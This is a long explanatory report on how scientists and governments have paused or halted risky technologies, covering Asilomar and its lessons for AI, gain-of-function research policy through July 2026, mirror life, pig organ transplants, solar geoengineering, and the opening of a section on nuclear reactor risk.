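Leaving out weapons was convenient as well as practical. Many people at the time thought the international treaty banning biological weapons had largely dealt with the problem, but some states later turned out to have violated it. Safety cabinets and weakened bacteria protect against a careless researcher but do little against someone who wants to cause harm and can choose a different strain. Deliberate misuse became a central issue in later disputes over virus research.

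Many participants also hoped that regulating themselves would keep the government from doing it. This motive is a reason to examine their rules closely, but it does not show that the rules were too weak. The scientists had to offer restrictions strict enough to satisfy outsiders, and these were stricter than the dangers turned out to require. Evidence that the whole field was too dangerous to continue would have been a harder test. Grace doubts that the scientists would have stopped unless that evidence was strong, since they wanted to resume their experiments and many thought that nobody should constrain science.

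It is also unclear whether the safeguards would have been enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace gives the example of a laboratory organism that escapes once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If an escape causes only a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay its destruction by only about a month. Asilomar's success at managing what proved to be small risks is therefore weak evidence that the same methods could contain a global catastrophe.

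Berg had mixed feelings. In March 1977, with Congress considering new laws, a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been right at the time, but he was not sure what he would do if he faced the choice again. He told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". His doubts then were more about the political reaction than about whether the pause had been cautious enough. In later life he was proud of the conference, though he admitted that the organisers were amateurs who "bungled things". Watson never came to approve of the moratorium, which he called "a silly emotional response".

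### Asilomar as a precedent for AI

Participants at an anniversary summit in February 2025 published 27 separate appeals, each supported by at least a tenth of those attending, rather than a single agreement like the one in 1975. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* lists one condemning biological weapons and another on AI in biology. One group discussed Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data, but within a month of publication a user had added such data and posted the altered model online.

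In 2026, the 1974 pause became part of the wider debate about slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system that could slow development. In Newsday's *Musings* (2026), a reader called on AI companies and scientists to hold a meeting like Asilomar. In October, Fountain's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example, and identified the obstacle as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) discussed the same comparison the next day.

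The biologists faced a similar but easier problem. Kumar notes that their field was small and mostly American, while AI research is huge and spread around the world. They also gave up only a few months' work on certain experiments and expected to resume after the conference. A pause meant to last until researchers can control much more capable AI might have no obvious end date.

The NIH could also enforce the rules by withholding grants, because it paid for most American research on recombinant DNA. Boyer co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, in 1976, after scientists had agreed on the first rules. Companies later followed the guidelines voluntarily, but by then the rules were normal in the field. By contrast, the leading AI developers are already commercial rivals, and no single funder can make them all wait.

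## Why has research that makes viruses more dangerous been stopped and restarted?

Since 2012, scientists or the US government have three times suspended research that makes viruses more dangerous. The first two suspensions ended once the government had a procedure for reviewing the work, although scientists still disagreed about how risky it was. The third began in May 2025, and in July 2026 the government banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. As with recombinant DNA, the government controls researchers mainly through grants, so its pauses have not bound laboratories funded entirely by other sources.

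CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines *gain-of-function research* as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to cause more disease, spread more easily or infect more kinds of host. Researchers do this work to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and treatments. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as adapting a flu strain to grow well enough for vaccine production. The dispute is about a small number of experiments that might produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Such a virus could escape from the laboratory, or someone else could use the research to make it.

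### The bird flu moratorium

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about half the people known to have caught it. In 2011, two US-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The US government's biosecurity advisers first asked journals to withhold the details, then agreed that they could publish revised papers.

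In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits and to let governments review their rules. The halt lasted a year, until the researchers declared it over in January 2013 for countries that had settled their conditions for the work. Researchers with US funding still had to wait for American rules. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two policy documents that the US government released the following month.

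The laboratories had used strict physical containment from the start, but no rule required anyone to consider, before the work began, whether it should happen at all. In 2007, the government's advisers had proposed a system for overseeing research that could be misused, but the government adopted its first such policy only in March 2012, when the altered viruses already existed.

### Why the government paused funding in 2014

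The next suspension followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. Another CDC laboratory sent out a sample of a mild flu virus without realising that H5N1 had contaminated it. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but defenders of the experiments were relying on the same kinds of precautions. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for researchers to stop creating potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks. Some virologists organised to defend the research, arguing that existing laboratories could do it safely.

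On 17 October 2014, the White House science office and the Department of Health and Human Services paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The government also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty NIH projects, and the agency later exempted roughly half of them.

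### How likely is a pandemic from a laboratory?

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published a risk estimate that year in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They started with American laboratories that handled dangerous germs at the second-highest level of containment. Staff there had caught four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. From models of how flu spreads, Lipsitch and Inglesby took a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives

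0.2% × 5% = 0.01% a year

0.2% × 60% = 0.12% a year

They therefore put the chance of a laboratory causing a pandemic at about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per year, and the deaths from such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, a single laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths a year. Ten such laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic.

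Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that research like his would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. That is about 3 × 10^-11 a year, over three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. The two sides differed on every input:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
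|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | Past infections with any dangerous germ in high-containment laboratories | Far lower, because none of those infections involved a virus |
| Chance of onward spread | 5 to 60 per cent | Far lower, because staff are vaccinated and can be treated and isolated after an accident |
| Credit for containment | Only what past infection rates already reflect | Large further reductions for his laboratory's equipment and procedures |

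Fouchier had good reason to object to the infection rate, because four infections are a small sample and a laboratory built for one project may well be safer than average. He could also point out that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people.

His own figure depends heavily on multiplying the benefits of several precautions, which is valid only if they fail independently. A single mistake can defeat more than one of them. At the CDC, for example, staff did not know that a sample contained H5N1, and people in that position have no reason to isolate themselves after a spill. Isolation also fails when nobody notices an infection in time. In 2004 a researcher infected with SARS at a Beijing laboratory passed it to others, and one of them died before health officials contained the outbreak.

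The 1977 flu pandemic is another reason to doubt a figure as low as Fouchier's. Its virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The virus had not been altered, and the cause remains uncertain, but one probable case in a century of virology is hard to reconcile with precautions that almost never fail.

Fouchier's result is also very sensitive to model error. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that his analysis of containment is wrong, and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right if it is. The risk is then at least

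10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7 a year

or once in ten million years. That is still a small risk, but it is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

Agreeing on the figure might not have settled the argument either. As Kent read it, British radiation policy allowed about five expected deaths in a million years. At Fouchier's upper limit of one pandemic in 33 billion years, a pandemic that killed 2 million people would cause about 60 expected deaths in a million years, so his limit does not show that the research would meet Kent's standard. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures exceed that standard tens of millions of times.

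### What the commissioned study found

During the pause, the NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits of the research. Gryphon's report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), did not establish which of the two estimates was more accurate. The firm had too little data on accidents and human error to give reliable absolute probabilities, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones.

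The assessment concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function experiments would add much to the risk of a pandemic. The most worrying were those that could combine easy spread with high lethality or the ability to escape existing immunity. It also found that some of the research had benefits, particularly for vaccines, that would be hard to get in other ways. The government's biosecurity advisers accepted that most of the work needed no new oversight, but said some experiments should not go ahead whatever their scientific value.

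The pause ended in December 2017. *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (The Verge Today, 2017) reported that proposals to make viruses more dangerous would go through an extra review before a final funding decision. A committee in the health department judged whether the benefits justified the risks, with no numerical limit on the chance of a pandemic. The department kept the reviewers' names secret. By early 2019, the department had approved projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories.

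The suspension lasted just over three years and ended with a new safeguard. This covered only research that the health department funded, and it depended on the funding agency to refer risky proposals. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in the years that followed.

### The end of a virus-hunting programme

Looking for dangerous viruses in nature carries some of the same risks as making them. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to collect viruses from wildlife in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Washington State University, which led the programme, expected to collect more than 800,000 samples and find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses. Researchers would then identify those most likely to infect people, which supporters hoped would give the world a head start on vaccines.

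Critics feared that field workers or laboratory staff might catch a virus that would otherwise never have reached people. They also feared that if researchers published a list of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic, along with their genetic sequences, anyone able to make a virus from its sequence would know which to choose. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned Congress about the second danger. Laboratory containment would not prevent it, because the harm comes from publishing the results.

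White House officials had privately raised concerns about DEEP VZN too, according to an investigation by David Willman in *The BMJ*. The investigation reported in September 2023 that USAID had quietly ended the programme. Nobody had published an agreed estimate of its risk, and no accident forced the decision. Ending it was easier than banning a field of research because one agency funded the programme and could withdraw. An earlier USAID programme, PREDICT, had already spent a decade collecting viruses in much the same way.

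### New rules, then a new suspension

The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute much more political. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes a new US policy from May 2024 partly to the pandemic and partly to concern about US-funded experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19.

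The 2024 policy required special review for more experiments than before, though fewer than officials had proposed in 2023. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on the riskiest experiments, while others warned against restrictive rules.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Two days after the order, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*, the agency stopped accepting applications for such work and withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy.

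According to the University of Maine's summary of a further NIH notice in June, the agency would terminate existing projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in force. The definition covered any research that might make an infectious agent or toxin cause more disease or spread more easily.

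Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts thought its vague wording would also cover low-risk research with large potential benefits. In July 2025 the microbiologists' society ASM (2025) wrote to the NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, alarmed that the agency had suspended dozens of grants, including some for research long recognised as essential to public health.

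### What the July 2026 policy bans

The replacement was due by early September 2025. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the White House science office approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The administration published it eight days later.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

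- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity or the effect of vaccines;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

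Earlier rules mostly required closer review of risky experiments. NIH's *Announcement* (2026) presents the new policy as the first explicit prohibition. The policy also covers far more than viruses that might cause a pandemic. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), it replaces a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on possible consequences. Harm to farming or the economy can be enough to bring research under the policy.

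Research that merely might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding, but only after a new review board recommends it. The board must make sure that the experiment will not cross into the banned category. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names, unlike those of the 2017 reviewers. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, wrote that agencies could no longer mark their own homework. This brings the system closer to the disinterested review that Kent wanted for colliders, although the funding agencies set up the board and still make the final decision on each grant.

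Scientists must halt an experiment immediately if it may have entered the banned category, and report it within 24 hours. Violators or their institutions can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

Privately funded research remains legal. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report this research to the government, but banning it would require a new law. The policy also allows purely computational research, such as using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

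### When the policy takes effect

Agencies had 90 days to set up the review board. That period ended on 18 October 2026 if it ran from the approval date, or on 26 October if it ran from publication. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of a report in *Science*, gives the later date. One section of the policy allows agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, which matches the mid-November start CIDRAP reported. Another allows them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance.

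The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the affected projects as paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Some projects will become eligible for funding again if the board clears them, while others will fall under the ban and stop permanently. The suspension had already lasted well over a year before the board was due to exist.

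### Too strict or too loose?

According to Huxiu, 40 NIH projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold when the policy came out, and about half involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, and drug-resistant strains are hard to treat, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics usually cure it, so scientists do not generally expect it to cause an explosive pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. Stopping these projects makes little sense if the aim is to prevent a global catastrophe.

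ASM (2026) argues that the definitions are too broad for such heavy penalties, that the line between banned and reviewable research is unclear, and that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and allows faster review in emergencies, but researchers deciding whether to start a project cannot be sure how officials will apply those provisions.

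Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. More specifically, she objects that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy only partly addresses this by instructing reviewers to consider outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and to ignore those that are possible but highly unlikely. Reviewers can apply this standard to a familiar experiment, but it gives them little help with a new one. It could also exclude some of the cases that worry Lipsitch most, since a reviewer might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a pandemic virus highly unlikely even though it is far too high.

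Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter controls for more than a decade, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording makes both outcomes possible. Its opening rules out some research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition of banned research directs reviewers to weigh the benefits for vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. A lenient board could use that footnote to approve much of what the policy appears to forbid. A university worried about losing its grants, however, might abandon harmless work before the board reviewed it.

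## Which technologies have been held back before their first use?

Scientists, funders and regulators have held back at least three technologies before they came into general use. Biologists who once hoped to build *mirror life* (organisms made from mirror-image molecules) now want nobody to build it. In the late 1990s, regulators in several countries halted or delayed trials of transplanting animal tissue into people because a pig virus might start an epidemic. Harvard University abandoned an experiment on *solar geoengineering* (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). Fear of a catastrophe was the main reason in the first two cases but probably not in the third.

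### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its molecules would fit together, so it could live and divide normally, but they would fit badly with those of all other living things.

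In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that this mismatch could make such a bacterium unstoppable. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears them, but to do so it has to recognise their molecules by shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that helps the body recognise an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. They would still need food, but many common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness.

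Thirty-eight scientists said they could not rule out that mirror organisms would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They gave no probability, but concluded that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe.

They also rejected the usual safeguards, and in their view the only adequate one is never to make the organism. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, much as the weakened *E. coli* of the 1970s could barely survive outside one. But someone else could remove that dependence fairly easily or copy the method to build a hardier version. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but they could not be used to treat every ecosystem.

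Some of the 38 had wanted to make mirror bacteria. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992. But at a workshop in February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

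Ornes (2026) describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* how the researchers changed their minds. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells and attended the workshop, recalled that it had included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who later warned Congress about virus hunting, had meanwhile begun studying the risk with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic threats. In 2022 he described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, but none could reassure him. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, then joined a group that tried and failed to disprove the danger.

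Her change of mind is some evidence, since it led her to give up a research programme. But failing to find a flaw in an argument is weaker evidence than an experiment, and nobody can test how a mirror bacterium behaves without building one.

According to the warning, the ability to build a mirror organism was probably at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates ten to thirty years. The geneticist George Church is more worried. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from the published research.

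### From meetings to a funding ban

Scientists discussed the warning at a series of meetings in 2025. One of the appeals from the Asilomar anniversary summit in February was that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Further meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, in Manchester in September and at the US National Academies in Washington later that month. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) quotes Glass as saying that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be a bad thing.

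Participants at the Washington workshop disagreed about how serious a threat mirror cells would pose in nature, and one said that significant evidence was lacking, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. He compared acting so early to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

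Institutions have responded to the prospect of mirror life mostly with statements and funding rules. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, called for international "red lines" well before the technology became feasible and suggested a dedicated global forum to define them. It warned that progress with mirror molecules could make mirror life cheaper to build and so let more people try.

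The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 goes further than these recommendations by banning federal funding for creating mirror organisms, though it mentions them only in footnotes. Huxiu reported that no government had passed a law against creating mirror life and that some scientists considered a ban premature.

Mirror life counts as stopped for now because funders have abandoned or prohibited the goal of creating it. Ireland reports that the scientists behind the warning know of no group actively pursuing it, but RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the aim of building a viable mirror cell. Mirror life is also easy to give up while nobody can make it. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a future drug company promising to build it and keep it safely contained.

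### Where should the line be?

Almost nobody objects to mirror molecules themselves. The body breaks them down slowly and tends to react to them only mildly, so they could be useful as long-lasting drugs. The 38 scientists wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, but they wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins from which someone could build a cell.

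The hardest dispute is about the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins far more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala would stop short of building one, because she thinks the steps from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. Zhu (2025) argues that it would greatly speed up drug discovery and would still be a long way from life. His version would make only small proteins, of about 300 amino acids. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different components, and nobody has yet characterised them all. No laboratory has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

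Zhu proposes using the creation of an ordinary cell from biological components as a checkpoint for regulating mirror organisms. He argues that governments will still have time to regulate then, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, and that they will know more. Kalra and colleagues reply that there are few reliable early warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as someone creates the first mirror organism.

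Zhu's checkpoint would at least be a visible sign, but it works only if governments act before scientists get from an ordinary cell to a mirror one. The record on altered viruses is discouraging, since the US adopted its first oversight policy only after scientists had made bird flu spread between ferrets. A rule against mirror ribosomes would leave a wider margin of safety, but it would do real harm to medicine if Zhu is right about their uses.

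The division between the two camps is also not strict. Ellington, who has ranked mirror life about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, told the Washington workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Such a ribosome might offer a route to self-replication if it were combined with a cell-free mixture that makes proteins and copies itself, and then enclosed in a membrane. Two of the 38 scientists, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, wrote *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”* with three others in Issues in Science and Technology, calling for a "clear, practicable line". The July 2026 policy does not mention ribosomes, but officials could require review of a ribosome project if they decide it might lead to a mirror organism.

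Both sides have interests in the outcome. Zhu's laboratory would lose its main project if funders refused to support work on mirror ribosomes, and GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that much of the recent campaign has had support from philanthropies concerned with existential risk. Experiments could settle part of the argument without either side having to trust the other. Sceptics point out that some sugars on the surface of natural germs come in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognise them. Researchers could test this further by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making a living mirror cell.

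### Pig organs and the fear of an epidemic

Surgeons have long wanted to transplant animal organs because too few people donate their own. By the mid-1990s companies were breeding pigs with added human genes to reduce rejection, and doctors had treated some patients with pig cells or tissue. But pigs carry *porcine endogenous retroviruses* (PERVs), whose genes are part of the pigs' DNA, so raising pigs in clean conditions does not remove the viruses. In 1997 Robin Weiss and colleagues in London showed that these viruses could infect human cells in the laboratory.

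A transplant would place a pig organ inside a patient whose immune defences doctors had weakened. A virus in the organ might adapt to the patient and then spread to other people. HIV was an alarming precedent because it descends from a chimpanzee virus and had spread widely before anyone identified it.

In early 1998 the Harvard transplant immunologist Fritz Bach and several colleagues called for a moratorium on transplanting animal organs into people until the public had debated the risk of an epidemic, which nobody could reliably estimate. They argued that a dying patient might reasonably accept some danger in return for an organ, but could not accept it on behalf of everyone else. David Sachs and other transplant researchers replied that year that the danger justified caution but not a moratorium.

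Regulators had already begun to act. In January 1997 a British advisory group published a report concluding that it was too early for human trials, and the government set up an authority to vet any proposals. In October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put trials involving pig tissue on hold until their sponsors could test for the viruses and inform patients about them. Some trials resumed within months. In 1999 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe called for a moratorium, and in 2001 US guidelines made further trials conditional on closed and screened herds, stored samples and lifelong monitoring of recipients. Lifelong monitoring conflicted with research subjects' normal right to withdraw and would be hard to enforce.

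The best early evidence came from people who had received pig tissue before these rules existed. In 1999 Khazal Paradis and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had tested 160 such patients, some treated more than a decade earlier, and found no PERV infection. This was reassuring but limited. If the treatment infected 1 per cent of patients, the chance of finding no infections among 160 would still be

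0.99^160 ≈ 0.20

or one in five, and an epidemic might need only one infection. Many of the patients had also had only brief contact with pig tissue, while a transplanted kidney would stay in the body for years.

In 2015 a team that included Church used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to inactivate all 62 copies of the viruses in a line of pig cells, and in 2017 researchers announced live piglets without active copies. The company eGenesis now breeds pigs with this change.

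In February 2025 the FDA cleared a United Therapeutics trial of pig kidneys, starting with six patients and allowing up to fifty. The pigs have ten genetic changes, mainly to prevent rejection and control the organ's growth, but they still carry porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs). The FDA did not clear a trial of eGenesis's PERV-inactivated kidneys until September. This order suggests that inactivating the viruses did not end the restraint, because regulators did not wait for it.

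The absence of infections in patients, along with virus tests and monitoring, seems to have made regulators willing to proceed. The long delay after that occurred because human bodies rejected pig organs, so some of the restraint usually credited to caution was a wait for the operation to work. Xenotransplantation, the medical name for such transplants, counts as paused and resumed, with safeguards that arrived after doctors had exposed patients to the risk of infection.

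One of those safeguards has since failed in a limited way. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave David Bennett a heart from a gene-edited pig, and he died two months later. His doctors found a pig cytomegalovirus that screening of the donor animal had missed. The virus may have contributed to the heart's failure, but there was no sign that it had infected Bennett's own cells or anyone else. Developers responded with more sensitive tests.

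### The balloon that never flew

The usual proposal for solar geoengineering is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight into space. Volcanoes do something similar. Mount Pinatubo released roughly 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991 and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. According to a summary in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* list, such methods could cool the planet relatively quickly but could also have many unintended consequences.

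The most frightening of these is *termination shock*. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the world used particles to hide a large amount of warming and then suddenly stopped, because of a war, for example, most of that warming could return within a decade or two.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was far too small to have caused anything like that. Its scientists planned to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres, release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust and measure how the particles behaved. Pinatubo's sulphur dioxide weighed about ten billion times as much. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from northern Sweden, would have tested only the equipment and released nothing.

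In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking the organisers of a Harvard solar geoengineering experiment to cancel a planned balloon flight. In their letter, they cited catastrophic risks, including termination shock. They also objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or the Swedish public, and argued that the technology might weaken efforts to cut emissions. The experiment's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had discussed it with people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, withdrew, and Harvard called off the flight in March.

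It never rescheduled. In March 2024 Harvard announced that the project had ended. Its leader, Frank Keutsch, said he wanted to pursue other research in the field. Neither Keutsch nor Harvard cited a new estimate of the danger as a reason.

Consent and politics explain the 2021 cancellation of the SCoPEx test flight better than catastrophic risk does. The flight would have released nothing, so it should not have troubled anyone concerned only about physical harm from the experiment. The objectors opposed the technology it might lead to, and the chance of a catastrophic termination shock was one of several reasons. This makes SCoPEx a weak example of an institution stopping a technology over a small chance of catastrophe.

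Private companies have gone further than Harvard did. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide since 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico said in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments after the company launched balloons there without permission. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. Because Harvard worked openly, opponents could petition a committee and object to a launch date, but a company with its own balloons needs much less cooperation.

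### What the three cases share

In each case the people who stopped gave up possible future benefits rather than an existing business. Those benefits could still be large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but most of that would be avoided climate damage spread across the world, which no laboratory could collect as income. Pig organs fit the pattern less well because drug companies had invested heavily in them by 1997, but the companies had no approved organs to sell and no patients depended on them yet.

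A few decisions were enough to halt these technologies because few groups could develop them. One launch company could ground the Harvard balloon, and a handful of regulators could hold up nearly every pig-tissue trial. In geoengineering, only careful research and global-scale cooling are limited to a few groups, since almost anyone can put a little sulphur dioxide in a balloon. No group can make mirror cells yet, but the UN board fears that more and more groups will become able to.

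Scientists also raised objections early. Adamala and Bach were questioning work in their own fields, so it was difficult to dismiss them as uninformed outsiders. The SCoPEx researchers, however, wanted to continue, and the decisive pressure came from the Saami Council and environmental groups. AI Impacts still gives scientists some of the credit for restraint in geoengineering as a whole, and says a scientific taboo on the subject was broken in 2006.

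## Why were some nuclear power plants shut down or never switched on?

Austria and the state of New York each abandoned a finished nuclear power station, and Germany closed seventeen reactors, largely because people feared a rare accident. These decisions were expensive because the plants had already been built and their electricity had to come from somewhere else. The feared accidents were local rather than global disasters, so engineers had some experience from which to estimate their likelihood, but their estimates had little direct influence on any of the three decisions.

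### How engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown

A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. If nothing removes the heat, the fuel melts and can release its radioactivity. Reactors therefore have emergency cooling systems and a nearly airtight containment building.

An *event tree* starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, that emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and that the containment fails 1 time in 10 when the fuel melts:

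| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | No melt | 10^-3 × 0.99 ≈ 10^-3 |
| Fails | Holds | Melt, small release | 10^-3 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 9 × 10^-6 |
| Fails | Fails | Melt, large release | 10^-3 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-6 |

The chance of a melt is the sum of the last two rows, or one in 100,000 a year.

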